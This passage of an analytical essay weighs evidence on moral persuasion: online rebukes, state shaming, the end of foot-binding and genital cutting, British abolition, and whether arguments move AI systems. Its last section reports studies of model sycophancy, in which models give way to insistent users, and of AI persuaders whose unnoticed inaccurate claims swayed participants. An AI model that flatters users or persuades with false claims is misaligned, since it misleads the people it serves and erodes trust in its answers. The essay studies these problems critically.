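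Politeness probably matters as well. *Collective moderation of hate, toxicity, and extremity in online discussions* covers more than 130,000 discussions on German Twitter over four years. The least hate followed when people gave their opinion without insulting anyone, even if they offered no facts. The study was observational, though, and people may be more polite in discussions that are already calm.

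### Borrowing an identity and an authority

Siegel and Badaan (2020), in *#No2Sectarianism*, tested whether a critic can make himself less of an outsider. They studied 957 Twitter users, most of them in the Gulf states, who had used slurs against Shia Muslims. An account named Mohammed Ahmed, which appeared to belong to a man from the Gulf, sent critical messages to all but a control group. Some messages mentioned no shared identity. Others reminded users that they and the Shia were all Arabs, or that they shared a religion, and half of these reminders came with an endorsement from a member of the elite.

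Only the religious message with an endorsement worked consistently. These are its effects on the average number of anti-Shia tweets per user, compared with the control group:

| Period after the message | Difference |
|---|---|
| Day 1 | −0.9 |
| Days 2 to 7 | −1.6 |
| Days 8 to 14 | −2.8 |
| Days 15 to 30 | −6.4 |

The later periods are longer, so the daily difference after the first day stayed roughly steady at 0.3 to 0.4 tweets. It showed no sign of fading within the month, unlike the effect of Munger's rebukes. The effect required both the shared religion and the endorsement. Siegel and Badaan think religious leaders may have shown users which behaviour their community accepts.

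In the matching half-month before the experiment, users had sent an average of about five anti-Shia tweets, but the median user had sent only one. The average fall of 6.4 must therefore come largely from a few people who sent a great many, so it doesn't describe the typical user.

Siegel and Badaan found no significant effect in the first two weeks among the fewer than 200 users in Yemen, Syria and Iraq. They suggest that criticism on Twitter isn't enough to stop people living in the middle of a sectarian war, but also note that the group was small. The small sample looks like the better explanation, because in the last period the estimate for these users was 6.2 fewer tweets, almost the same as for everyone else but far less precise.

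### When governments condemn one another

Governments and campaigners also condemn whole states, which political scientists call naming and shaming. According to the University of Chicago's *When does shaming work*, condemnation can isolate a government, cause a public outcry and embarrass its leaders into complying. Leaders can comply without changing their minds. A president who abolishes flogging to end his country's diplomatic isolation, for example, may still think it a good punishment.

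The political scientist Rochelle Terman began to doubt shaming as a tactic when she found it was often counterproductive in her work for an organisation concerned with women in Muslim-majority countries. In *The Geopolitics of Shaming*, she uses cross-national data, survey experiments and case studies to work out when it backfires. She writes in Public Seminar that criticism from friends and allies is more credible and works better, but that it is hard to get friends to criticise each other. Rivals criticise each other all the time, and the target often responds with defiance, so shaming is most common where it is least likely to work.

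Suppose the donor government that wanted a poorer country to stop flogging thieves is an old ally. Its complaint puts a useful friendship at risk, so people in the poorer country have some reason to believe that it cares about flogging. A rival has no such friendship to lose and may enjoy complaining. Once a rival has complained, people also see the flogging law as a test of their country's independence, and repealing it looks like surrender. The president can then win votes by refusing to change the law, even from citizens who dislike flogging but dislike the rival more.

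In such cases the public may be right to suspect the critic's motives. According to Cronin-Furman's *Beyond the Backlash* (2025), the central claim of Terman's book is that shaming may have little to do with wanting to improve the target's record. Hornsey's participants distrusted outsiders whatever their qualifications, which looks like prejudice, but a citizen who notices that the rival never mentions floggings in its own allies' prisons has better grounds for distrust.

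It is hard to measure how often shaming makes governments behave worse. CISAC's *State shaming often ineffective* says that shamed states often go on to commit more violations, but critics don't pick their targets at random. A government that has just begun to arrest journalists will attract condemnation, and it will probably arrest more the next month whether or not anyone condemns it. A survey experiment avoids this problem by randomly choosing which citizens read about foreign criticism. It can show that the criticism makes them angrier or more loyal to their leaders, but it can't show that the government then arrests more journalists. Terman therefore has good reason to use both kinds of evidence.

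Her finding about allies also has two possible explanations. An ally's criticism may work because people believe it, or because they fear the ally will stop buying their country's exports. The second would be bargaining by Elster's standard, even if the ally never mentions trade.

### People who overhear

Much condemnation reaches people other than its target. An essay in Inside Story lists many statements by Australia's foreign minister, Penny Wong, including ones on Myanmar's airstrikes, Thailand's deportation of Uyghurs and the treatment of women in Afghanistan. She is unlikely to have expected the statement on Afghanistan to change the Taliban's views. But it might encourage an Afghan woman who reads it, or make it a little harder for other governments to accept the Taliban's treatment of women as normal.

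The evidence that rebukes influence onlookers is promising but limited. In Gennaro and colleagues' Twitter study, hateful tweets received about 2.0 likes on average in the control group and about 0.9 when they drew a reply about the minority's point of view. Bystanders may have been less willing to like a tweet once somebody had objected in public. But part of the drop is automatic, because nobody can like a tweet that its sender has deleted, and the result was no longer statistically significant after correction for testing several outcomes. *Tackling hate speech online* (2025), a British experiment with 250 adults, found that seeing others object to hate speech did not, overall, change what bystanders said they would do.

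None of these four Twitter experiments measured what people believed after being rebuked, so they can't show whether anyone became more or less racist. A man who deletes his tweet may be ashamed of it or only worried about his job. Either way, a campaigner who wanted to spare the people he insults has partly succeeded, but she can't yet tell whether he respects them any more than he did before.

### What arguing morally does to the person who argues

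Condemnation might also harden the views of the person who delivers it. In *Why Moral Advocacy Leads to Polarization and Proselytization*, Abeywickrama, Rhee and colleagues asked people to write arguments for opinions they already held. In one experiment, 218 Australian students rated a policy that would limit home thermostats to 20 degrees in winter. About half then defended their position in moral terms and the others in practical terms, such as costs and benefits. Everyone then rated the policy again.

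The students who had written moral arguments did not become detectably more extreme than the others. The researchers did find an indirect link, in that moral arguments contained more language about loyalty, authority and purity, and students who used more of this language tended to move further in the direction they already favoured. But students who were growing more certain anyway may have used stronger words as a result. The link also did not appear in the next experiment, in which 115 Americans wrote about immigration. Abeywickrama and colleagues acknowledge both problems, but the title of their paper overstates these results.

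In the American experiment, one direct difference was that people who had argued in moral terms were more eager to persuade others, including opponents, and more confident that they could, than people who had argued in practical terms. The difference was about 0.4 standard deviations. The experiment had no comparison group that wrote nothing, so moral arguments may have increased this eagerness or practical ones may have reduced it.

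The researchers see the eagerness as a danger and recommend practical arguments to reduce conflict. That advice is hard to reconcile with Luttrell's experiments, in which practical arguments worked worst on people who held their opinion for moral reasons. Wanting to talk to the other side is not bad in itself, since a campaigner who has given up on the ranchers will never persuade them. The confidence is more worrying, because a campaigner who has just listed all the reasons that convince her may be less inclined to ask the ranchers what would convince them.

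## How have communities given up practices that outsiders condemned?

The experiments on rebukes followed people for at most two months, and none concerned a custom that a whole community had kept for centuries. Historians and social scientists have covered longer periods by studying how the Chinese stopped binding girls' feet, how Britain abolished slavery in its colonies, and how some African villages stopped cutting girls' genitals. In each case we can ask who argued against the practice, whose values they appealed to, and whether people changed their minds before they changed their behaviour.

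### Foot-binding in China

The political scientist Gerry Mackie (1996) describes footbinding in China in *Ending Footbinding and Infibulation*. When a girl was six to eight years old, her family bent her four smaller toes under the foot, forced the sole towards the heel and wrapped the foot tightly to keep it about four inches long. This caused years of extreme pain, and perhaps one girl in ten died. In 1835, 50 to 80 per cent of women had bound feet, depending on the place. Families said they bound their daughters' feet so that the girls could marry well.

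China's Manchu rulers banned foot-binding in 1665 and threatened harsh penalties, but people continued the practice. Another edict in 1847 also failed, and liberal Chinese scholars condemned the custom throughout the nineteenth century with no visible effect.

In 1874, missionaries founded the first anti-foot-binding society for their converts. Its members pledged not to bind their daughters' feet or let their sons marry women with bound feet. The idea of a pledge came from American campaigners against alcohol. Western women founded a national society in 1895, aimed at the non-Christian elite. In 1897, Chinese reformers set up their own headquarters in Shanghai, and they eventually had 300,000 members.

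Footbinding then collapsed. Mackie reports that in Tinghsien, a conservative rural area south of Peking, 99 per cent of women had bound feet in 1889, 94 per cent in 1899 and zero in 1919. These figures must describe girls born around those dates, because older women's bound feet did not recover. Big Think's *How to Change Society* quotes a passage that gives the same interpretation.

The reformers told people that no other country bound women's feet and that foreigners ridiculed China for it. They also explained the advantages of natural feet in Chinese cultural terms. The philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah stresses national honour, arguing that educated Chinese came to see foot-binding as a disgrace to a country they wanted the world to respect. This resembles Williams's account of blame, in which Leo starts knocking because he wants Julia's respect. A father who rejected foot-binding only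 to protect China's reputation would have had no objection to it if foreigners had admired bound feet, but his daughter could still walk because he rejected it.

Some people had changed their minds long before they changed their behaviour. A missionary reported in 1865 that some Chinese parents thought foot-binding useless but felt they had to do it so that their daughters could marry properly. Persuading these parents that the custom was bad would have achieved nothing, since they already agreed.

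### Why no family could stop alone

Mackie compares foot-binding to a rule of the road. In 1967, Sweden switched from driving on the left to driving on the right all at once. Even if every Swede had preferred the right, nobody could have switched alone without risking a crash. Mackie calls such a practice a convention, meaning that each person's best choice depends on what the others choose.

Efferson, Vogt and colleagues, in *Female genital cutting without a cutting norm*, set out a simple version of this model for genital cutting, which works equally well for foot-binding. Suppose that a marriage is worth *b* to a family, and that the practice costs it *c* in pain and illness, where *c* is smaller than *b*. Families meet at random to arrange marriages, and a match succeeds only if both families follow the practice or neither does. If a share *p* of families follow it, then:

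- a family that follows it can expect *pb* − *c*
- a family that doesn't can expect (1 − *p*)*b*

The two are equal when *p* = (*b* + *c*)/2*b*. If *b* is 10 and *c* is 2, this tipping point is 60 per cent. When more than 60 per cent of families follow the practice, the rest do better by joining them, and when fewer do, everyone does better by stopping. So if everyone follows it now, more than 40 per cent have to stop together. If a campaign convinces parents that *c* is really 6, the tipping point rises to 80 per cent, and just over 20 per cent stopping together is enough.

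A pledge helps because parents make promises about their sons as well as their daughters. Families who pledge can marry their children to one another, so a fairly small group can give up the practice before the rest of the community does. They then have a reason to recruit other families, since each new one gives their children more people to marry.

On this account, years of education can bring a community closer to giving up a practice without changing anyone's behaviour. Mackie therefore advises reformers and their funders to measure progress by attitudes rather than behaviour. This advice follows from the model, but it is risky because a campaign that is making no progress could look the same as one that is about to succeed.

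### When a pledge by 30 families is enough

A researcher interviewed in Colby College's *Beyond the Tipping Point* argues that families differ, whereas the simple model treats them all alike. One family might stop cutting when half the community has stopped, while another might wait for 70 per cent.

In each of two hypothetical villages of 100 families, 30 families pledge to give up a practice together. Each remaining family has a threshold, the number of families that must have stopped before it will stop too.

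| Families | East village | West village |
|---|---|---|
| Join the pledge | 30 | 30 |
| Threshold of 25 | 20 | 10 |
| Threshold of 45 | 25 | 35 |
| Threshold of 70 | 25 | 25 |

In the East village, the pledge is enough to make the 20 families with a threshold of 25 stop, bringing the total to 50 families. The next 25 then stop, making 75, and the last 25 follow.

In the West village, only 10 families have a threshold of 25. The number of families that have stopped reaches 40 and stays there, because no other family will stop until 45 have. Yet the villages are very similar. Among the families outside the pledge, the average threshold is about 48 in the East and 51 in the West.

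With just five more pledges from families with a threshold of 45, the West village's total would have gone from 35 to 45, then to 75, and finally to 100. A visitor who saw only the results might wrongly conclude that the East village had better campaigners or kinder parents.

### Did the pledges end foot-binding?

Mackie discusses a rival explanation by the anthropologist Hill Gates in a footnote. Foot-binding was more common where women could work with bound feet, for example by making textiles at home. Gates argues that it declined when cheap factory goods replaced what these women made. The people she surveyed almost never remembered hearing propaganda against the custom, so she doubts that the societies did much to end it, except perhaps in cities and among the elite.

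Mackie thinks the two explanations are compatible, since villagers may have copied wealthier families who had heard the campaign. He has a stronger argument against the broader claim that foot-binding ended because Chinese families were modernising, which is that family life was changing much too slowly to explain such a sudden collapse. Foot-binding disappeared in cities between about 1895 and 1912, but according to a later urban survey, parents still arranged 54 per cent of marriages between 1900 and 1938, and 31 per cent of those in the late 1940s.

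That reply doesn't account for Gates's evidence about the countryside. Villagers who had never heard of the societies can't have been keeping a pledge. The pledges probably mattered in the cities, but we can't tell how much they contributed in places like Tinghsien.

### A village in Senegal

Mackie predicted in 1996 that pledges like those in China would help end female genital cutting, which means removing or injuring parts of a girl's genitals for non-medical reasons. Two years later he learned that villagers in Senegal who had never read his article had made such a pledge. He tells their story in *Female Genital Cutting*.

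Senegal's movement to abandon female genital cutting began in Malicounda, a village of about 3,000 people, where 39 people were taking a class run by an organisation called Tostan. Tostan taught reading, health and problem-solving over many months and never told anyone what to do. When the facilitator, who came from an ethnic group that doesn't practise cutting, raised the subject, the participants refused to take part and began speaking their own language. After several days, the women started to compare experiences and realised that cutting had caused problems they had each blamed on something else. A former cutter from a nearby village told them she had stopped because the operation had almost killed her daughter. The village imam ruled that Islam doesn't require cutting and revealed that his own daughters were uncut.

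The women persuaded the rest of the village, which publicly gave up cutting in July 1997. Some neighbouring villages sent them hostile messages. The people of Keur Simbara were interested but said they couldn't stop without consulting their relatives in ten other villages. A local facilitator and a 66-year-old imam who had taken the class spent eight weeks visiting these villages. In February 1998, representatives of thirteen villages with a total of 8,000 people declared that they would stop as well.

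This is much what the convention model predicts. People learned about the harm first, then stopped as a group, and one village waited for the families its children married into. But Mackie was looking for support for his own theory. His evidence that Malicounda kept its promise came largely from villagers, who said they would punish anyone who broke it, so a family that had broken it would have had good reason to hide it.

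Researchers have since compared people in the Tostan programme with others who did not take part. *A realist synthesis of controlled studies to determine the effectiveness of interventions* reviews evaluations from Mali, Senegal and Burkina Faso. In Mali, opposition to cutting rose among participants, but only 8 per cent of them had opposed it at the start, compared with 25 per cent of the comparison group, so they had more room to change. The result is also based on what people said about cutting, and participants may have learned which answer Tostan hoped to hear.

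Another review, *What interventions are effective to prevent or respond to female genital mutilation?*, concludes that public declarations were highly effective at preventing further cases when communities received support afterwards. In Senegal, village chiefs can also fine families who pledge to give up cutting and then break their word, according to *Geographic Variation of Female Genital Mutilation and Legal Enforcement in Sub-Saharan Africa*. Some families may therefore keep their pledge because they fear a fine, even if others have changed their minds.

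### Families who differ from their neighbours

If female genital cutting is a convention, we would expect nearly every family in a community to do it, or almost none. Efferson and colleagues tested this in Gezira, a state in Sudan, in 2013. They didn't want to rely on what parents told them, because parents know that people who ask about cutting usually want to stop it. Families there put henna on a young girl's feet only when they have her cut, so the researchers photographed the feet of girls starting school. Doctors also asked each girl whether she had been "purified", the local term for being cut. The study covered about 2,300 girls in 45 communities.

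One community had an estimated cutting rate of 100 per cent. The rates in all the others fell between 0 and 100 per cent, with no gap separating communities that cut from those that didn't. Families who cut their daughters seemed to live next door to families who did not.

The researchers looked for signs that each community contained two groups, one that married only cut women and one that married only uncut women. They gave 2,260 adults a computerised test of whether they associated pictures of cut and uncut girls with good or bad words. Two opposing norms should have produced two clusters of scores, but the scores formed a single cluster.

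The photographs could make communities look more mixed than they were, because the girls were about six and some families may have been waiting to have their daughters cut. Mackie reports that the most severe form of cutting usually happens at around eight. But Efferson and colleagues say that families in Gezira usually have girls cut before they start school, and the test of adults' associations doesn't depend on the girls' ages.

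These results are strong evidence against the version of the model in which all families are alike. Efferson and colleagues say explicitly that the results don't show that families ignore their neighbours. In every community, some adults said they would refuse a marriage because of the other family's practice. If families have different thresholds, a community can stay mixed, like the West village, where 40 families have stopped and 60 haven't. In that case, campaigners can't assume that a large pledge will win over everyone else.

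Sonja Vogt, one of the researchers, suggested to the University of Zurich that a public declaration might simply bring together families who were already inclined to stop. Other families may have private reasons for cutting, unrelated to fitting in. The study did not test any interventions, as Efferson told the journalist Rasha Dewedar, so it can't show how often this happens.

### A film about a family that disagrees

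The variation within communities gave the researchers an idea for persuading people without bringing in foreign values. If neighbours and relatives already disagree about cutting, a film can let them argue it out. Efferson, Vogt and Fehr, in *The Seduction of Applied Conformity*, describe four 90-minute films they made about an extended family in Sudan. The main plot was a drama of love and deception. Three of the films also had a subplot, taking up 30 per cent of the running time, in which relatives disagreed about cutting:

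- In the first, they argued about values, including health, Islam and femininity.
- In the second, they argued about how cutting affects a girl's marriage prospects.
- In the third, they argued about both.

The fourth film didn't mention cutting and served as a control. Unlike *Uncle Tom's Cabin*, the other three didn't consistently take a side, and the characters who supported cutting weren't villains.

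In the first experiment, 189 people in five communities watched a randomly assigned film and took the association test straight afterwards. According to a press release reposted by Anthropologist in the Attic (2016), all three films about cutting improved attitudes towards uncut girls immediately. The second experiment involved 7,729 people in 122 communities. Researchers randomly assigned films to groups of communities and tested people a week later.

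After a week, the film that combined both arguments had raised scores by 0.11 compared with the control, on a scale from −2 to 2. The estimated effect was 0.07 for the film about marriage, which was borderline statistically significant, and 0.05 for the film about values, which could easily be chance. The combined film may have worked best because a parent who decides that cutting is unhealthy can still worry that nobody will marry her daughter.

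The second experiment is unusually large, and the random assignment gives good evidence that the combined film caused the change. But the change was small, and according to Nature Asia, the researchers measured attitudes only once after the film, so nobody knows how long it lasted. They also didn't check whether viewers had fewer of their daughters cut, and someone who feels more warmly towards uncut girls may still be waiting for her neighbours to stop first.

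### Laws, payments and clinics

Governments have often tried to stop female genital cutting by banning it. Mackie reports that British attempts to ban it in colonial Kenya provoked political resistance, and that Jomo Kenyatta used them in nationalist agitation among his fellow Kikuyu. A Kikuyu mother who doubted the custom might have felt that abandoning it meant siding with the British. Mackie also reports that Senegal's own 1999 law made some people defiant but gave others a new argument for stopping.

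The effect of such laws is hard to measure. *Evaluating the effectiveness of the violence against persons prohibition act* (Nzeribe, Amadin and colleagues, 2026) compares how common cutting was in Nigeria before and after a 2015 law, but such a comparison can't separate the law's effect from a decline that had already begun. The law may also have little effect in practice, since *Impact of the Stopcut project on the practice of Female Genital Mutilation/Cutting* (Olunuga, Robinson and colleagues, 2025) describes enforcement in Nigeria as weak and progress as slow.

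Campaigners have also offered traditional cutters other ways to earn a living, but the review that praised public declarations found this largely ineffective. Such offers are bargaining rather than persuasion, and they do not change the minds of the parents who hire the cutters.

A campaign can change a practice without ending it, as happened in Egypt. Elnakib, Sallab and colleagues (2025) found in *Medicalization of female genital mutilation in Egypt* that cutting has become markedly less common among younger women, but that medical staff increasingly carry it out. Arguing only from health risks encouraging this shift to medical staff. If a visitor tells the Kikuyu mother that girls fall ill after being cut, she may agree and take her daughter to a doctor to be cut.

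Many new evaluations of campaigns have designs that make success hard to judge. *Shifting social norms, behavioural intentions and opposition to female genital mutilation* (Matanda, Mchenga and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 2,235 people in Kenya at a single point in time and asked whether they had attended community discussions about cutting. People who already disliked the practice may have been keener to attend. *Targeting a future generation free from female genital mutilation* (Kimario, Isack and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 452 young Tanzanians before and after an awareness campaign but had no comparison group, so they might have changed without the campaign.

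### Slavery and people who profit from a practice

Parents who bound their daughters' feet could have been better off if everybody had stopped, but slave owners made money from slavery. A pledge to stop can't end a practice that people want to continue, so opponents of slavery needed another way.

Quaker activists started Britain's movement to abolish slavery. The historian Christopher Leslie Brown, in *Making Sense of Moral Change*, thinks the American Revolution and its aftermath help to explain why it began in the late 1780s and not earlier. According to HistPhil's *New Works in the Field* (2023), large numbers of pamphlets, poems and sermons about the horrors of slavery soon circulated, and people of all classes boycotted sugar grown by slaves. Conservatives reacting against the French Revolution then halted the movement for a time. It recovered thanks to persistent campaigners at home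 and resistance by enslaved people in the colonies. Parliament abolished the slave trade in 1807 and slavery in 1833.

The philosopher Elizabeth Anderson uses this history to argue that moral argument needs organised protest behind it. People with power over others find it easy to believe that they deserve it, and they can usually ignore anyone who disagrees. Petitions, boycotts and revolts make disagreement harder to ignore. The University of Bath's *Movements must be built from the bottom up* recounts her example of John Newton, a deeply religious man who took part in the slave trade without scruples. He came to look back on it with horror only after the abolitionist movement had begun to challenge it seriously.

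In *The Quest for Free Labor*, Anderson (2014) argues that people can test moral principles by trying to live by them, and that they are more likely to correct their biases if everyone affected takes part. Suppose a planter defends slavery by saying freed people would never work for wages. Emancipation tests his claim, and the freed people can explain what the results mean. If they leave his plantation to farm their own land, he may call them idle, but they can answer that they are working harder than ever and only refuse to work for him.

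In *Structural Transformation and Value Change*, Figueroa and Fouka (2023) studied who joined the British abolitionist movement by collecting about 12,000 petitions that towns sent to Parliament between 1788 and 1833. Industrialising places sent more of them. On a surviving 1806 petition from Manchester, manufacturers were the largest group of signatories and tended to sign early.

Manufacturers also had little to lose from abolition. Only one manufacturer in Parliament had links to plantations, compared with 30 per cent of members with merchant interests and 7 per cent of those with noble titles. But money can't be the whole explanation, because the nobles were no keener on abolition than the merchants, despite having fewer links to plantations. Manufacturers in Parliament also spoke more often about harm and fairness, even in debates on other subjects. Figueroa and Fouka conclude that industrialisation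 gave more power to people who already had the values and the freedom to oppose slavery.

This makes it hard to say how much the campaigners' arguments achieved. They seem to have persuaded a large part of the public, since about a fifth of British men over 15 signed petitions in 1833. They were less successful with slave owners, and members of Parliament who owned slaves were significantly more likely to vote against abolition. The law forced the owners to free their slaves anyway, and compensated them. Ruth would have a harder task than the British campaigners, because almost everyone she could appeal to in her society accepts slavery.

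The British case supports Anderson's claim that protest can help, but it can't show that protest is necessary. Industry was growing, enslaved people were rebelling and campaigners were publishing pamphlets in the same decades, so we don't know what would have happened if one of these had been missing.

### Insiders and forgotten failures

In China and Senegal, outside criticism spread widely after local people adopted it and argued for it in their own terms. Chinese reformers argued that foot-binding damaged their country, and in 1908 a committee of Chinese women took over the society that Western women had founded. In Senegal, an imam could tell other Muslims what their religion required and point to his own daughters, which a foreign doctor could not have done. Mackie thinks foreign condemnation of foot-binding still helped Chinese reformers more than the xenophobia of some Western campaigners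 hindered them, and he doesn't think outsiders should keep quiet.

Hornsey's experiments suggest that people may listen to an insider because they trust her motives. The convention model adds a more practical reason. A mother who joins a pledge can offer her son as a husband for her neighbour's uncut daughter, while a visitor can only promise that somebody will marry the girl.

But insiders often fail too. Chinese scholars condemned foot-binding for most of the nineteenth century, and families ignored them. Insiders may also take up a foreign criticism mainly when their community is already beginning to change. Their campaign would then be partly a sign of change rather than its cause.

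Choosing famous successes makes this problem worse. Mackie already knew that foot-binding had ended when he asked why. His prediction about Africa was a fairer test because he made it in advance, but he heard about Malicounda because its pledge had worked. A village where 30 families pledged and the other 70 kept cutting their daughters would probably never have made the news. To find out how often pledges work, researchers would have to list every village where people made one in a given year and check a decade later how many of their daughters were uncut.

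## Can moral argument change an AI system, and can an AI system change people?

Villagers in China and Senegal, despite their differences with their critics, also loved their children and disliked pain, so a persuader could appeal to those shared feelings. An AI system might have neither of these feelings. In *No Universally Compelling Arguments* (2008), the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky argues that for every argument, however convincing people find it, some possible mind would reject it.

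One of Yudkowsky's reasons is the number of possible minds. A trillion bits could describe about two to the power of a trillion of them, and a claim about all of them is false if there is even one exception. His other reason is that when an AI system accepts an argument, something physical happens inside it, such as a transistor switching to +3 volts. An engineer could build an almost identical system with a device that sets the transistor to −3 volts at that moment. Yudkowsky pictures the device as a little grey man who climbs out of a trapdoor. The argument can't prevent this, because it has effects only through the system that processes it.

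The counting argument is weak on its own, because all those minds could still share any property that a mind must have. The grey man example is harder to dismiss, because it describes how to build a mind that the argument wouldn't move. A defender of universal arguments would have to say that such a machine isn't rational, and so limit the claim to rational minds. Neither point refutes Korsgaard's theory, because it doesn't imply that her proof would move someone like Street's Caligula.

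The claim isn't specific to morality either, as *No Universally Compelling Arguments in Math or Science* (2013) points out. In Yudkowsky's example, two minds see four red balls and one white ball drawn from a barrel. Both follow the same rules of probability, but they started with different assumptions, so one puts the chance that the next ball is red at 5/7 and the other puts it at 2/7. The barrel's contents are a matter of fact even though the two minds reach different conclusions.

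Yudkowsky was warning people who expected any sufficiently advanced AI to discover the right morality by itself. He accepted that some arguments might persuade every neurologically intact human. Language models are also a tiny and unusual part of the space of possible minds, because developers train them to predict human writing, including sermons, court judgments and family quarrels. Experiments are needed to find out whether moral arguments influence them.

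One reader suggested giving an AI plenty of knowledge about what humans think is right and wrong and letting it work out who is correct. Yudkowsky asked what code would make that judgment, and where the code would come from. A language model's way of making such judgments comes mostly from training. It may respond to a good argument against cruelty because it has learned from people who do, but different training could have made it respond differently.

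### What an argument changes in a language model

A language model writes a reply by calculating which words are likely to come next. This calculation depends on the text the model receives, which includes the conversation so far and usually instructions from the company that runs the service. It also depends on the model's parameters, which are numbers set during training that normally stay fixed while people use the model.

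Suppose a woman asks a model whether it is wrong to flog thieves, and the model gives her arguments on both sides. She then describes the injuries and argues that no theft deserves them, and the model replies that flogging is wrong. Her argument is now part of the text the model responds to. If she asks her first question again in a new conversation, she will probably get both sides again.

Some services store notes about a user and add them to later conversations. A note that this woman opposes flogging might lead the model to condemn it whenever she asks, but a judge in another city would still get the old answer. To change the answer for everyone, the developer has to train the model further. It could include her conversation in the training material, but the result would depend on which replies the training rewarded, and a bad argument could have the same effect as a good one. This training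 isn't persuasion in O'Keefe's sense, because it alters the parameters directly and leaves the model no freedom to reject the change.

Training can also make a model too agreeable. Developers often ask people to compare replies, then train the model to produce the kind those people prefer. *From Sycophantic Consensus to Pluralistic Repair* (Vishwarupe, Shadbolt and Jirotka, 2026) cites research by Sharma and colleagues showing that raters sometimes prefer well-written agreement to a correct reply that contradicts them. A model trained on such preferences learns to please people by agreeing with them, which researchers call sycophancy. When the model adopts the woman's view of flogging, it may be responding to a good argument or just to obvious signs of which answer she wanted.

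### Pressure without an argument

Vishwarupe and colleagues tested how models respond when a user objects to their answer without adding evidence or argument. They wrote 198 short exchanges about health, money, civic life, relationships, work and disputed facts. In each one, the user asks for advice and asserts an opinion, the model answers, and the user complains or insists. In the example that explains the scoring, a man plans to put his whole emergency fund into one cryptocurrency. The model advises against it, he says it is being too cautious, and it tells him that going ahead makes sense.

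Claude Sonnet 4.5 moved towards the user's view in 73.2 per cent of the 198 exchanges, and the May 2024 version of GPT-4o did so in 81.4 per cent of the 100 it was given. Three coders from outside the research team judged whether each revision had a principled basis, such as a new consideration. They found such a basis in 18.4 per cent of Claude's revisions and 11.2 per cent of GPT-4o's. The models did best on disputed facts, where they sometimes kept to the evidence, and worst on relationships and work.

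The figures for principled revision are less informative than they seem, because the user never offered an argument. A revision could be principled only if the model came up with a new consideration itself. The coders also had to record a capitulation whenever the basis for a revision was unclear. That rule would tend to make the capitulation rate too high, although the paper treats the rate as a minimum. A third of the users' claims were broadly correct, so moving towards the user was sometimes an improvement.

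The biggest gap is that no user offered a good argument. Insistence alone moved Claude about 73 per cent of the time, so good arguments would have to move it more often, say 95 per cent of the time, to show that it was responding partly to reasons. Until someone makes that comparison, a model's agreement is weak evidence that anything has convinced it.

### Does a model have commitments to appeal to?

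Taylor's method of argument starts from something the listener already accepts. Libert, Prinzhorn and Henselmans (2026), in *Moral Competence Before Moral Content*, tested whether models have moral commitments stable enough for this. They put nine models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, in three scripted situations and made them choose between two defensible actions:

- A chemical leak is spreading, and an engineer wants the model to intervene, but its instructions say to wait for legal review.
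- A confused elderly customer might be sold a more expensive plan.
- Someone joining a financial service asks how it uses personal data, and the model can answer directly or only link to the policy.

The researchers wrote each situation at five levels of seriousness, with five versions at each level that gave the same facts in different words. They ran every version 100 times. A model with a settled commitment should act much the same way whatever the wording. But the rate at which Claude Sonnet 4.6 chose a particular action differed by up to 99 percentage points between versions at the same level of seriousness. For GPT-5.4 the largest difference was 97 points, and eight of the nine models had at least one difference of more than 50 points.

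The models behaved consistently in some cases. Claude Sonnet 4.6 recommended the more expensive plan 96 per cent of the time when the extra cost was trivial, but 2 per cent when it was half the customer's monthly pension. It also answered the question about personal data directly in almost every run, sometimes even after the legal team had found errors in the internal documents and the customer had asked for the link instead. Kimi K2.6 usually followed its instructions and gave only the link.

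Libert and colleagues offer two explanations, and their data fit both. A model may have an underlying policy that the wording obscures, or it may have no underlying policy and only respond to particular words. Three forced-choice situations are also weak evidence for the paper's subtitle, which says that such agents "lack the prerequisites for coherent alignment".

The results make it harder to show that an argument has changed a model's moral view. If the woman's argument raises the rate at which a model condemns flogging from 30 to 80 per cent, the new wording alone might have caused the increase. A researcher would need to try the argument in several wordings and compare it with a bad argument for the same conclusion. The researcher could then ask the model about something the woman never mentioned, such as caning schoolboys, to see whether the change went beyond flogging.

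### AI against debating champions

An AI system that gives way to an insistent user can still be very persuasive when it is told which side to argue. Researchers were already testing short policy messages written by GPT-3 on Americans in 2022, according to Stanford Sociology's *LLM-generated messages can persuade humans on policy issues*. Researchers have since pitted newer models against experts.

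Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, ran four experiments between October 2025 and May 2026. In the first three, people rated a position on British policy from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a human or an AI system, and rated it again. Nobody told them which they were talking to. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, who had chosen the positions and done about eight hours of paid research. These are the changes the human persuaders produced, compared with a chat about something non-political, and the AI systems' lead over them:

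| Human persuaders | Change they produced (points) | AI's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Winners of a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |

The debaters then practised against the AI that had beaten them and saw what it would have written in their place. They still trailed by 4.1 points.

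The AI's main advantage seems to have been how much it could write. It produced 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54. When the researchers limited the AI to human length and speed, it was about as persuasive as the coached debaters. It also made fewer checkable claims under these limits, about 12 per conversation instead of 37. Across the different groups of persuaders, those who made more claims changed opinions more, and inaccurate claims were about as closely associated with persuasion as accurate ones. Participants were poor at noticing when their partner was making things up.

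Most of the effect had faded when the researchers contacted people again five to ten months later. The AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' from 7.3 to 0.4, too little to distinguish from zero.

The fourth experiment measured real donations by letting participants give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with a neutral chat, talking to the AI raised donations by about 21 pence, and talking to professional canvassers raised them by about 7 pence. The canvassers had to type, although they presumably do much of their work face to face. Neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new donation four and a half months later.

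### Did the AI persuade across a difference in values?

These experiments show that AI can persuade people to support policy positions they had opposed. Among participants who opposed the position at first, 48 per cent supported it after talking to an AI, compared with 24 to 34 per cent after talking to a human, depending on the group of persuaders. Some of those who switched had probably started near the middle of the scale, but the difference between AI and humans is large.

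But people who share the same basic values can still disagree about a policy because they expect it to have different effects. Hackenburg and colleagues told the AI to persuade by providing information, which is most useful when people disagree about effects. The strict moralist who cares nothing for strangers could read 37 facts about unemployment and believe them all without being persuaded. The researchers measured whether people accepted the policy, so we can't tell whether anyone came to care about something new. The donation experiment didn't test this either, because most people already think it is good to help children.

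### Arguments written to fit the listener's morality

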